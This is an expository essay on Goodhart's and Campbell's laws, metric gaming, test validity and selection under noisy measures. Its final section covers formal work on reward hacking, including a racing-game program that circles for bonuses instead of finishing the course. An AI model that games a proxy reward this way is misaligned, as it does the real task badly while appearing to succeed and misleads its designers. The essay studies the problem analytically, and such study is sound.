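# When a Metric Can Be Gamed: Context, Unwritten Rules and Goodhart's Law

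## What it means to game a measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to become a less reliable guide once people use it to make decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to school tests, crime figures and scientists' citation counts. In each case, people have a reason to improve the number because it affects decisions about them, and some ways of improving it do nothing for what the number's users care about.

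People disagree about whether every metric can be gamed. On Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, a commenter named vasco offered the time of a 100-metre race as a counterexample to Goodhart's law. A race is simple and everyone has perfect information about it, vasco argued, so "a metric is just a metric and it works great". Another commenter, godelski, replied that running competitions ban certain shoes. A soft sole protects the foot but wastes some of the runner's energy, so the maker adds a material that returns the energy, which makes the runner both safer and faster. It is hard to say at which step the design became cheating. A following wind or a drug would also lower the time, and the stopwatch would be accurate in every case. On this view, a race time resists gaming only because the rules of athletics exclude such help.

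vasco conceded that the counterexample "requires the metric AND the context", which is close to godelski's view that a metric has no meaning without context. They still disagree about whether the time is a sound metric on its own, with some rules attached, or is sound only because of those rules.

### The terms

A measure is a rule that assigns a number to a person, an organisation or an outcome. It becomes a metric when somebody uses it to make decisions, such as whom to pay, pass or promote. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make the same distinction in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. The goal is what the people who chose the metric want, and a proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal it does not fully capture. Gaming means raising the metric (or lowering it, where low is good) by actions that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. The setting is everything around the measure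 that affects how people read or use it.

By these definitions, whether a runner has gamed a 100-metre time depends partly on what the time is used for. If the goal is to find out who ran fastest on a given afternoon, the time comes about as close to the goal as a measure can. But Manheim (2023) mentions in *Building less-flawed metrics* that a sports team may use 100-metre times as a metric for athleticism, which relates only indirectly to success in the team's own sport. Suppose a football club does this. A player could spend the summer practising sprint starts and cut his time without getting any better at football. He would have gamed the metric without breaking a rule or wearing a special shoe, even though the stopwatch and track are the same as in the race.

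A commenter called AnthonyMouse argued that even a perfect measurement of something a buyer wants can be a bad metric, because the buyer also wants other things. This seems right. His example was a contract for a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The buyer really does want the ship to be fast, and we can suppose its speed can be measured without error. But if speed is the only target in the contract, the bidders will sacrifice everything else, including the survival of the passengers. Better instruments therefore will not settle the matter. AnthonyMouse was disagreeing with godelski, who had roughly blamed imprecision in the proxy, on the grounds that there are no objective metrics, only proxies, since even a metre reaches us through a tape measure.

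### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. L. D. Price, writing in the Bank of England's bulletin, had fitted equations to past movements in the money stock and had judged them accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche (1974) quoted this conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, when the Bank's economists returned to the subject.

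In the early 1970s, central banks in Britain and several other countries began to set targets for the money stock as a way to control inflation. The money stock can be defined in several ways, and each country chose the definition that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with total incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the quantity each country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

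Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", and the evidence behind it was slight. A central bank that picks whichever relationship has fitted best so far has probably picked one that fitted partly by luck and will fit less well later. Some of the extra decline could therefore have happened even if nobody had reacted to the target.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is broader than Goodhart's own remark, which was about a relationship between two quantities. He implied that the count of money had lost its connection with incomes, not that statisticians had become worse at counting it.

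The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, so he may well have preceded Goodhart. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) proposes two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

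Campbell's example of the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves, illustrates both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could make it inaccurate by leaving a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or by not recording it until they had solved the crime. They could also damage the administration of justice by bargaining with a burglar caught in the act, who would get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. Skolnick, whose work Campbell was drawing on, believed that many burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Campbell took such cases seriously but described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

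Robert Lucas, an American economist, had a more technical target. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, considers models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x the outside forces that include government policy, e a random shock, and θ a set of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they feed different values of x into the model and leave F and θ alone. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise how people decide what to buy, save and produce. People make those decisions in the light of what they expect, and a new policy changes what it is sensible to expect. So θ moves when x does. The estimates may have been perfectly correct before the change, and the model may forecast the next few months very well. It still gives no reliable account of what a different policy would do.

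His discussion of consumption makes this concrete. Suppose that people spend a fixed fraction k of what they regard as their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who relates spending to current income will then find a slope of

k × Var(lasting income) / (Var(lasting income) + Var(temporary income)).

If k = 0.9 and the variance is 4 for lasting income and 1 for temporary income, the slope is 0.72. If the government then starts to pay irregular one-off rebates that raise the variance of temporary income to 4, the slope falls to 0.45. An official who expected households to spend 72 pence of each extra pound will greatly overestimate their spending, even though the households follow the same principle as before.

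Nobody in this example is gaming anything, because the households have no target to meet and may never have heard of the slope. In Campbell's cases, people with a stake in a number distort both the number and their own work. Goodhart's remark covers some cases of both kinds. He thought it contained the core of Lucas's critique but was rather more general, because authorities that have set a target want to be seen to hit it. They may change their own behaviour to do so, or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. A short note, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, distinguishes Goodhart's law, which describes the value of a measure, from Campbell's, which describes the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. It also quotes Cat Hicks's opinion that "most of the time we mean Campbell's law", which is fair if the subject is gaming.

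### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism instead of by author. Some of the everyday examples here come from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018).

- Regressional failure comes from noise, because whoever selects the highest scores also selects the largest lucky errors. Height goes with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.
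- Extremal failure happens when a proxy reaches values at which its ordinary relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal failure happens when the person using the metric intervenes and thereby breaks its link with the goal. Pupils who sit near the front tend to get better grades, but the pattern will probably disappear if the teacher moves the weakest pupils there.
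- Adversarial failure requires somebody else, with different goals, who responds to the metric. If the same teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on the seat, pupils will compete for the front row and the grade will be a poorer guide to what they have learned.

Only adversarial failure is gaming as defined above. A metric that nobody can game may still mislead, because the other kinds of failure can ruin a metric even among people who are honest or do not know it exists. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric.

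A single case can also be of more than one kind. In a well-known and possibly invented story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them. The breeders were adversaries, but their method was causal because they found a source of dead cobras that the authorities had not considered.

### The parts of a setting

"Context" is too loose a word to test anything with. It helps to break the setting into five parts, which the race illustrates.

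| Part of the setting | In a 100-metre race |
| --- | --- |
| The actions available | Training, choice of shoes, drugs |
| What the number counts towards | A medal, a place in the next round, a contract with a football club |
| The conditions of measurement | Wind, the surface of the track, hand or electronic timing |
| Who keeps the record | Officials, or the runner with his own watch |
| What everyone takes for granted | That the runner covers the whole distance, on foot |

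Cases from Campbell suggest that each part can matter by itself, though none of them is a controlled comparison.

Soviet factories show that gaming a measure depends on the actions available to the people being measured. The total weight, number and monetary value of a factory's products were all useful summaries of its output before planners turned them into production goals. A nail factory would make its largest nails when the goal was weight and its smallest when the goal was number. When the goal was monetary value, factories would settle on a single product to avoid stopping production to retool. Managers could do these things because they were free to choose what to produce. A factory equipped to make only one size of nail could not have gamed the weight or number goal by changing sizes.

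Campbell compares votes with census figures in Chicago to show how a number's use can affect whether people game it. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. The comparison is suggestive, but votes and censuses differ in many other ways.

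School tests are closer to a case where the measure stays the same while the conditions change. Campbell allows that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but thinks they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. He also reports rumours that some schemes gave the initial test in a way that kept pupils' scores down, so that the later test would show a bigger gain. Such a scheme could use the same questions as an honest one.

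The police in the clearance-rate example could drop complaints without much risk because there was no independent record of them. Manheim says that anyone who designs a metric should routinely ask who can change the data.

The assumptions everyone takes for granted are the hardest to see in advance. In Texarkana, an experimental programme paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. Most people considered this scandalous because the contractors, though they had kept to the wording of the agreement, had broken a condition that others had assumed without spelling it out.

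### Where the fault might lie

There are three possible answers to the question of what makes a metric open to gaming.

The Soviet case counts against the simplest form of the view that the fault is in the measure and the remedy is to find a good one. Weight, number and value had all worked tolerably well before they became goals, and replacing one with another shifted the distortion without removing it.

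Heavy use does not seem to ruin every measure equally, which is awkward for the view that the fault is in the setting. If that view were right, whether a measure survived would depend only on the incentives, the record-keeping and so on. Campbell says the American cost-of-living index is an established tool of decision-making, yet seems relatively immune to distortion. That might be due to how the index works or to the institution that produces it, and he recommends studying the institutions to find out.

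The remaining possibility is that being gameable is a property of a measure and its setting together, not of either alone. The same test could then be sound in one school and worthless in another, where a different test might do well. Whether a 100-metre time is open to gaming would depend on what the time is used for and what the runners can do to influence it.

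## Errors that arise when nobody is gaming

Suppose a school gives its pupils a surprise test and offers the highest scorers places in an advanced class. Some of these pupils know the subject well, and some guessed luckily. Raising the pass mark selects for both knowledge and luck. No pupil has acted strategically, so it is natural to blame the test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional failure, and it is probably the best argument for putting the fault in the measure alone.

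### How much of a high score is luck

Call what a pupil really knows G (for goal), the error N (for noise) and the reading on the test M, so that M = G + N. Suppose that G and N are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. A pupil with a reading of m could have any level of knowledge g, provided that the error was m − g. The likelihood of each combination is proportional to

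exp(−g² / 2Var(G)) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2Var(N)),

where Var, the variance, is a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. Plotted against g, this is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where g / Var(G) = (m − g) / Var(N), which gives

expected goal, given a reading of m = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

Suppose both variances are 1. A pupil with a reading of 3 then has an expected knowledge level of 1.5, and the other half of the reading is luck. The same ratio linked spending to income in the example of Lucas's households, with temporary income in place of the noise.

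Suppose a second school gives the same test, with the same amount of noise, to pupils who are much more alike. Their knowledge has the same mean but a variance of only 0.25. A reading of 3 then implies an expected level of 3 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6. Very few pupils in this school are far above the average, so a very high reading is more likely to be due to luck. A pupil would need a reading of 7.5 for the school to expect a true level of 1.5.

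The error therefore comes partly from the measure. A test without noise would produce no error of this kind in either school. But the size of the error also depends on who takes the test, so nobody could work it out from the test alone.

The error is also milder than it may sound. Within one school, students with higher marks can still be expected to know more, so a school with no other information can do no better than take the top scorers. Its new class will be weaker than its marks indicate, but the school can predict this and discount the marks accordingly.

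This causes more trouble when somebody has to choose between people from different groups. In the illustration, a pupil with a reading of 2 from the first school is a better choice than a pupil with a reading of 3 from the second. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) describes a medical programme that uses an intelligence test to select applicants from two ethnic groups. Suppose the test works in the same way for both groups but ability varies more in one of them. The same score will then predict different job performance in each group, and a programme that wants the best doctors may have to set the pass mark at 115 for one group and 120 for the other. Most people would call that unfair, and Borsboom remarks that it would be hard to explain in court.

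### When stricter selection stops helping

With normal distributions, a stricter threshold always yields a little more of the goal. This may not hold for other distributions, depending on their tails.

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. A tail is light if extreme values become rare very quickly, and heavy if they do not. Under a normal distribution with a variance of 1, about one value in 740 exceeds 3 and about one in a billion exceeds 6. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x raised to some negative power. If that power is −2.5, doubling x cuts the chance by a factor of less than six, however large x is. The exponential distribution, where each further step of a given length cuts the chance by the same factor, is the usual dividing line between light and heavy tails.

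In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the goal, and to its correlation with the measure, when someone keeps only the cases with the highest readings and becomes more and more selective. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation among the remaining cases drops to about zero, which makes pushing the measure further useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative, which makes pushing further harmful. In the cases below, the error is independent of the goal.

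| Goal and error | Average goal as selection tightens |
| --- | --- |
| Both normal | Keeps rising |
| Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error | Rises, then levels off |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected group |
| Both power laws, heavier tail on the goal | Keeps rising, and the measure becomes almost perfect at the top |

The two middle cases are easiest to understand by comparing a person whose goal is 1 with a person whose goal is 0. To pass a threshold of m, the first needs an error of at least m − 1 and the second an error of at least m. If the error is exponential with an average of 0.5, the first person is about 7.4 times as likely as the second to pass any threshold above 1. Raising the threshold above 1 therefore removes the same share of good and bad candidates, and the average goal of those who pass stays at about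 0.66.

Suppose instead that the error follows the power law with exponent −2.5. At a threshold of 2, the better person is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At 11 the better person is only 27 per cent more likely to pass, and at 101 only 2.5 per cent. At such a high threshold, anyone who passes needs a very large error in their favour, and a difference of 1 in the goal hardly matters. Selection is then nearly random, so the average goal returns to where it began.

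Before that happens, the order at the top of the list becomes misleading. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error someone needs to pass, the further an error that is large enough will typically overshoot. Someone who does poorly on the goal needs a larger error to pass, and so tends to get a higher score than a better person who also passed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between the measure and the goal can fall to about −0.5 among those selected, even if the measure tracks the goal very closely in the whole group.

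They draw a rule of thumb from this. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal in the whole group, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping nearly half of the candidates, and with 0.99, 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few employers or universities could achieve.

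However, the rule is not general. It does not apply to normal error. In an example where the goal and the error both followed power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a harmful effect only when selection reached about one case in four million. They could prove nothing for log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, but their computations suggest that the goal may rise, fall and then rise again. Telling which of these situations applies requires knowing the shape of the tail, which is hard to learn from experience because so few observations fall there.

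Excessive selection may lose everything that moderate selection gained, but as long as the error is independent of the goal, the people selected cannot be worse, on average, than people chosen at random. This is because a person who does better on the goal has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as a person who does worse.

### When the error depends on the goal

That guarantee fails if the error is not independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an ordinary check for bias would not detect a problem. But the tail of the error is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. The exponent in the error's density goes from −5 at the best level of the goal towards −4 at the worst. As the threshold rises, very bad cases therefore make up a growing share of the extreme readings,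 and the expected goal falls without limit.

Dependence can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first take a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with a covariance of c. The covariance is positive if the error tends to be high where the goal is high, and negative if it tends to be low there. Provided that the goal varies more than the error, they prove that the expected goal among readings above a high threshold m is approximately

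m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(N) + 2c).

When c = 0, the multiplier is the ratio from the school example. If Var(G) is 1 and Var(N) is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.67 with zero covariance, 0.62 with a covariance of 0.3 and 0.78 with a covariance of −0.3. It is highest when the covariance is negative because the test then understates the ablest people, so anyone who still gets a very high reading is probably very able.

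In each of these cases the goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure among those selected falls to zero because their readings all bunch just above the threshold and differ too little to tell people apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. A lack of correlation between test marks and later success among students already admitted therefore does not show that the test was useless for admitting them.

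Without the condition about the variances, the multiplier can be negative. If Var(G) is 1, Var(N) is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so higher readings go with a lower goal. But nobody would have a reason to adopt such a measure, because it would be negatively correlated with the goal in the whole group.

The second case is worse. The goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given extreme error then requires an even smaller goal. When the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the expected goal is about 0.01 if the error's density falls with the third power of its size, and about 0.001 if it falls with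 the fourth. When the goal and error were independent, a heavier tail was the danger, so the shape of the error's distribution alone doesn't determine whether further selection is dangerous.

(The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for a goal that falls to its minimum, so they count the independent power-law case as weak.)

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence might arise without anybody misbehaving. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown them. The measure of the user's satisfaction is correct except that it overstates, by a factor of ten, how firmly the user's tastes are anchored. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best available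 version had a true score of 56,539.

The researchers chose the numbers themselves and do not offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it is still useful for identifying the source of the error. The measure fails badly because the simulated users' tastes are less firmly anchored than it assumes. If their tastes had matched that assumption, the same formula would have given measured satisfaction identical to true satisfaction for every version.

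### What is valid, the test or its use?

Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long disputed almost the same question. They call a sound test "valid" but disagree about what the word applies to.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional guidelines for testing in the United States. The National Council on Measurement in Education has published them with two other organisations since 1966, according to its page *Testing Standards*. They define validity by how well evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests", as quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016). Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise says that people validate a proposed interpretation or use, not the test or its scores. He wants them to write out the whole argument from a person's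 answers to a claim or decision, including its assumptions, and then judge whether it is complete and plausible.

The psychologist Samuel Messick had earlier defined validity even more broadly, as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. The National Academies, an American scientific body, list six aspects of validity from his work, one of which concerns the consequences of testing.

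For example, a reading of 3 implies a level of 1.5 in one of the two schools and 0.6 in the other, so a claim about what the reading means has to specify the school.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this approach. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Validity is then a property of the test and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the test or does with the scores.

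Borsboom had defended calling tests valid at greater length in his dissertation. He considers the objection that tests are only instruments, while people do the measuring and interpret the results, so calling a test valid is as odd as calling it true. He replies that this is a complaint about vocabulary, and he uses an invented "number test" to show what the opposing view loses. The test only asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He then interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so the interpretation is valid even though the test is not.

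Defenders of the Standards could object that they never had such perverse interpretations in mind. Borsboom answers that the only interpretations of interest have the form "this test measures that attribute", and that such an interpretation is true exactly when the test measures the attribute. Calling it valid would then add nothing to calling it true. This answer works for a psychologist who wants to know what an intelligence test measures. It is less convincing for a metric, because the claim that matters often has another form, such as "pupils who score above 60 will cope with the advanced class".

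He has a better reply to the example of the schools. If somebody measures a set of rods without error, and all the rods are the same length, the correlation between the reading and the length is zero, because neither varies. It would be absurd to conclude that the metre stick no longer measures length. He argues that the population affects the correlation but not the ability to measure. By the same reasoning, the test in the more uniform school still measures knowledge, and only how much the school can infer from a high mark has changed.

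Gaming raises problems for both positions. Suppose some pupils have bought the answers to a test and nobody has found out. All the available evidence may still support the usual interpretation of the marks. Taken literally, a definition of validity in terms of evidence would make that interpretation valid until somebody discovers the fraud. A supporter of the definition can say that validity is always provisional, but it seems more natural to say that everyone was mistaken about it. Borsboom's distinction between validity, a property of a test, and validation, the work of finding out whether a test has it, fits the case better.

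The same fraud is awkward for the claim that validity belongs to the test. If every pupil has bought the answers, differences in knowledge no longer cause differences in marks, so the test is no longer valid for knowledge, even though its questions haven't changed. Borsboom's definition refers to a "measurement procedure", and he could reply that keeping the answers secret is part of the procedure. That is reasonable, but it counts secrecy as part of the test, when most people would call it part of the setting.

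Most gaming is less complete than this. If a few pupils have the answers, or many have learned tricks for multiple-choice questions, knowledge still affects the marks. Borsboom's definition does not require knowledge to be the only cause, so the test remains valid. He thinks validity has no degrees, and he treats how well a test measures as a separate question. A valid test in this sense may be very easy to game. He writes in one place that the property of interest includes blocking the influence of other attributes, which would be a stricter requirement, but this is hard to reconcile with his claim that bias has no direct bearing on validity.

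In Kane's approach, gaming is a failed assumption. A school that uses marks to place pupils in classes must assume that the marks reflect what the pupils know. If the school later uses the same marks to judge teachers, it must also assume that teachers can raise them only by teaching well. The first use might survive scrutiny even if the second does not. Examining each use separately helps anyone worried about metrics, because it brings out the added assumption that gaming would break.

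Borsboom complains that such broad conceptions put too many virtues under one word. Accuracy, predictive power and fairness can conflict, as they did in the choice of medical students, and nobody knows how to combine them into a single score. He compares ranking tests by overall validity to asking whether the American baseball team is better at baseball than the Dutch football team is at football. His warning is fair, because an official whose metric has failed cannot learn from a verdict of "invalid" whether to rewrite the questions, guard the answers or stop using the scores for that purpose.

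But his definition does not cover many metrics that people use. He says that when researchers calculate socioeconomic status from income, neighbourhood and education, they are constructing an index rather than measuring something, so the question of validity does not arise. He also sets aside tests designed purely to predict. The items that together predict best tend to overlap least, and they probably measure several different things. A university ranking that combines staff numbers, research income and reputation would fall outside the definition for similar reasons, however much the universities manipulated it.

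Suppose players at the football club that judges them by their 100-metre times spend a summer practising sprint starts. Their times still depend on how fast they cover the distance, so on Borsboom's definition the times are still a valid measure of sprinting speed. Kane would instead ask the club why it expected faster sprinters to be better footballers, and whether that reason still holds for players who have trained to improve their times.

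## The actions open to the people being measured

The football club that judges its players by their sprint times could keep them in football training all year and time them without notice. The players would then have no free summer to practise sprint starts, which is the easiest way to improve their times without helping the team.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that takes the available actions into account. They write about reinforcement learning, in which an artificial intelligence program tries out different behaviour and receives numerical rewards. Its designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward a proxy, and the program may learn to collect the reward while doing the real task badly. In one racing game, a program steered its boat in circles to pick up bonus items instead of following the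 course. Skalse and colleagues also cite a newspaper report of similar behaviour by people, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The definition can apply to universities as well as programs because it needs only a set of options and two ways of scoring them.

### When a proxy is hackable

In this field, a policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation. An environment consists of the situations that can arise, the actions possible in each, and the chance that a given action leads from one situation to another. Together, a policy and an environment determine the expected total reward. J_goal(π) is this total for policy π when the rewards express the goal, and J_proxy(π) is the total when they express the proxy.

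The goal and the proxy are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) < J_goal(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy and lower the goal. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the goal and the proxy are unhackable. The definition depends on both the policies and the environment, so a proxy can't be called hackable or unhackable by itself.

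Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot can clean any combination of the rooms, or none, so it has eight policies. The owner values the three rooms equally, so the goal is [1, 1, 1].

Suppose the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a proxy of [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is safe because the robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen. Performance on the goal may stay level but cannot fall. If the owner rewards only the attic, a proxy of [1, 0, 0], the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both of the other rooms. The owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned, so this proxy is hackable.

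Rounding can cause the same trouble. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. As a rough guide, an owner can leave things out of the proxy if together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in. Beyond that, Skalse and colleagues found no simple test that avoids comparing every pair of sets of rooms.

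If the goal stays at [1, 1, 1] and the proxy at [1, 0, 0], but the robot has a weaker battery that lasts for only one room, the proxy is no longer hackable. (This and the other variations on the robot below are illustrations.) The robot can now clean the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen, or stay in its dock. Cleaning the attic scores highest on the proxy, and no other policy does better on the goal. The proxy was hackable before only because the robot could clean two rooms that the proxy doesn't reward in one go.

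Whether a metric is hackable can also depend on the environment. Suppose a research team must choose between a modest project worth 1 and an ambitious one worth 5, and its metric is the number of projects that succeed. If both are certain to succeed, they tie on the metric, so the team can't raise its score by choosing the less valuable one. Now suppose the ambitious project succeeds only half the time and is worth nothing if it fails. Its expected value is 2.5, still well above 1, but its expected score is 0.5, against 1 for the modest project. The metric is now hackable, even though the team's options and what the metric counts are the same as before.

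### Why blending options matters

If the robot with the weak battery can choose at random each morning, the proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable again. The robot can now clean the attic on half the days and stay in its dock on the others, which gives it an average of 0.5 a day on both the proxy and the goal. Cleaning the bedroom every day gives it 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal, so the random policy is better on the proxy and worse on the goal. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is also hackable, because the same random policy does better on that proxy than cleaning the kitchen every day, but worse on the goal.

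People can mix options without choosing between them at random. For example, a teacher who spends a third of her lesson time on test practice is mixing two ways of teaching, and she can change the proportion by a few minutes a week.

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises the example. If a set of policies contains an open set, any proxy that is unhackable on it is either trivial, meaning that it gives all the policies the same score, or equivalent to the goal, meaning that it ranks them in the same order. The exception is when the goal is trivial. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes at least one policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

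To see why, suppose the robot with the weak battery cleans the attic with probability p, the bedroom with probability q and the kitchen with probability r. Its expected score is p on the proxy [1, 0, 0] and p + q + r on the goal. If a policy leaves room to raise p by 0.01 and lower q by 0.02, that change raises the proxy score by 0.01 and lowers the goal score by 0.01.

The same manoeuvre works in general because the expected reward is a weighted sum. Each term is how often the policy takes some action in some situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. Later rewards may count for less. Unless two such sums rank all the policies the same way, or one of them is the same for every policy, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set of policies guarantees that this change is possible.

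A second proof appears in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which also extends the result to errors about the environment.

The theorem still applies when we exclude policies that nobody seems likely to choose, such as having the robot spend half its days in the dock, which is a poor way to score well on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, and separately only policies that are nearly deterministic, meaning that they almost always take the same action in a given situation. Both sets contain an open set, as the theorem requires.

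Suppose the robot cleans the attic on 95 per cent of days and stays in its dock on the rest, which gives it 0.95 on both the proxy and the goal. A second robot cleans the attic on 90 per cent of days and the bedroom on the rest, which gives it 0.9 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Both are nearly deterministic and within 0.1 of the best proxy score, yet the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. But choosing the first robot now loses only 0.05 on the goal. In this example, any robot within 0.1 of the best proxy score must clean the attic on at least 90 per cent of days, so it cannot fall far short of the goal either. The theorem establishes that a reversal exists, but not how large it is.

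### When the options form a short list

The second theorem is more encouraging. For any goal and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. Many real choices come from a short list, such as which of three examinations to sit.

The proof starts with a proxy identical to the goal and gradually changes it into its opposite, which reverses the order of every pair of policies that the goal ranks differently. Expected rewards change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before they can switch order. At the first new tie, the proxy gives equal expected reward to at least two policies that the goal ranks differently, but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair.

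For example, suppose the original robot has a full battery and can't randomise, and we slowly reduce the kitchen's reward, starting from [1, 1, 1]. Nothing goes wrong until the reward reaches 0, where cleaning the attic ties with cleaning both the attic and the kitchen. Below 0, the robot would score higher by leaving the kitchen dirty. Stopping at 0 gives [1, 1, 0], the safe proxy from before. If the robot can randomise, this procedure fails as soon as the reward drops. Even at 0.99, the proxy puts two very similar mixtures in the wrong order.

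*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this theorem must also require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation. The original version requires only a finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts.

The case of exactly two policies, one of which the goal favours, shows why. A proxy must either rank them in the same order as the goal, which makes it equivalent, tie them, which makes it trivial, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The same is true of a robot that can only choose to clean the attic on none, half or all of the days, because any proxy that ranks one of these policies above another also determines the rank of the third. The omission is minor, and the condition usually holds when there are three or more policies that differ in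 more than one respect.

Even in its corrected form, the theorem does not guarantee that the safe proxy will be useful or easier to measure than the goal. Suppose the owner does not mind whether the robot cleans the attic as long as it has cleaned the other two rooms. If the reward is a sum over rooms, it can express this only by giving the attic a reward of 0, but then cleaning the attic also counts for nothing when the other rooms are dirty. Skalse and colleagues found other cases where any proxy that keeps the goal's existing ties and adds another must rank all the options equally.

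Some sets of policies are infinite but contain no open set, and a proxy can be safe on some of these sets and hackable on others. Suppose the robot with the weak battery may either clean the attic every day or divide its days in any proportion between the bedroom and the dock. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is then safe, because every mixture of bedroom and dock scores 0 on it and none does better on the goal than cleaning the attic. If the robot may instead clean the bedroom every day or divide its days between the attic and the dock, the same proxy is hackable, for the reason given earlier.

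### What the definition leaves out

Most jobs are closer to the blended case than to the short list, because people can usually move a little time or effort from one task to another. Nearly every metric an employer might use is therefore hackable by this definition, so the definition isn't much help in telling good metrics from bad ones.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it treats the goal and the proxy symmetrically, so a pair of policies counts against a proxy even if nobody would ever find one of them. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but the existence of such a policy would still make the proxy hackable.

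Simple policies that do well on the goal and badly on the proxy are more worrying. A program may discover them early in its training, when further improvements still raise both scores, and its designers may trust the proxy before the two scores diverge. Something similar could happen at work if staff respond to a new metric by doing the obvious useful things first and discover the tricks later.

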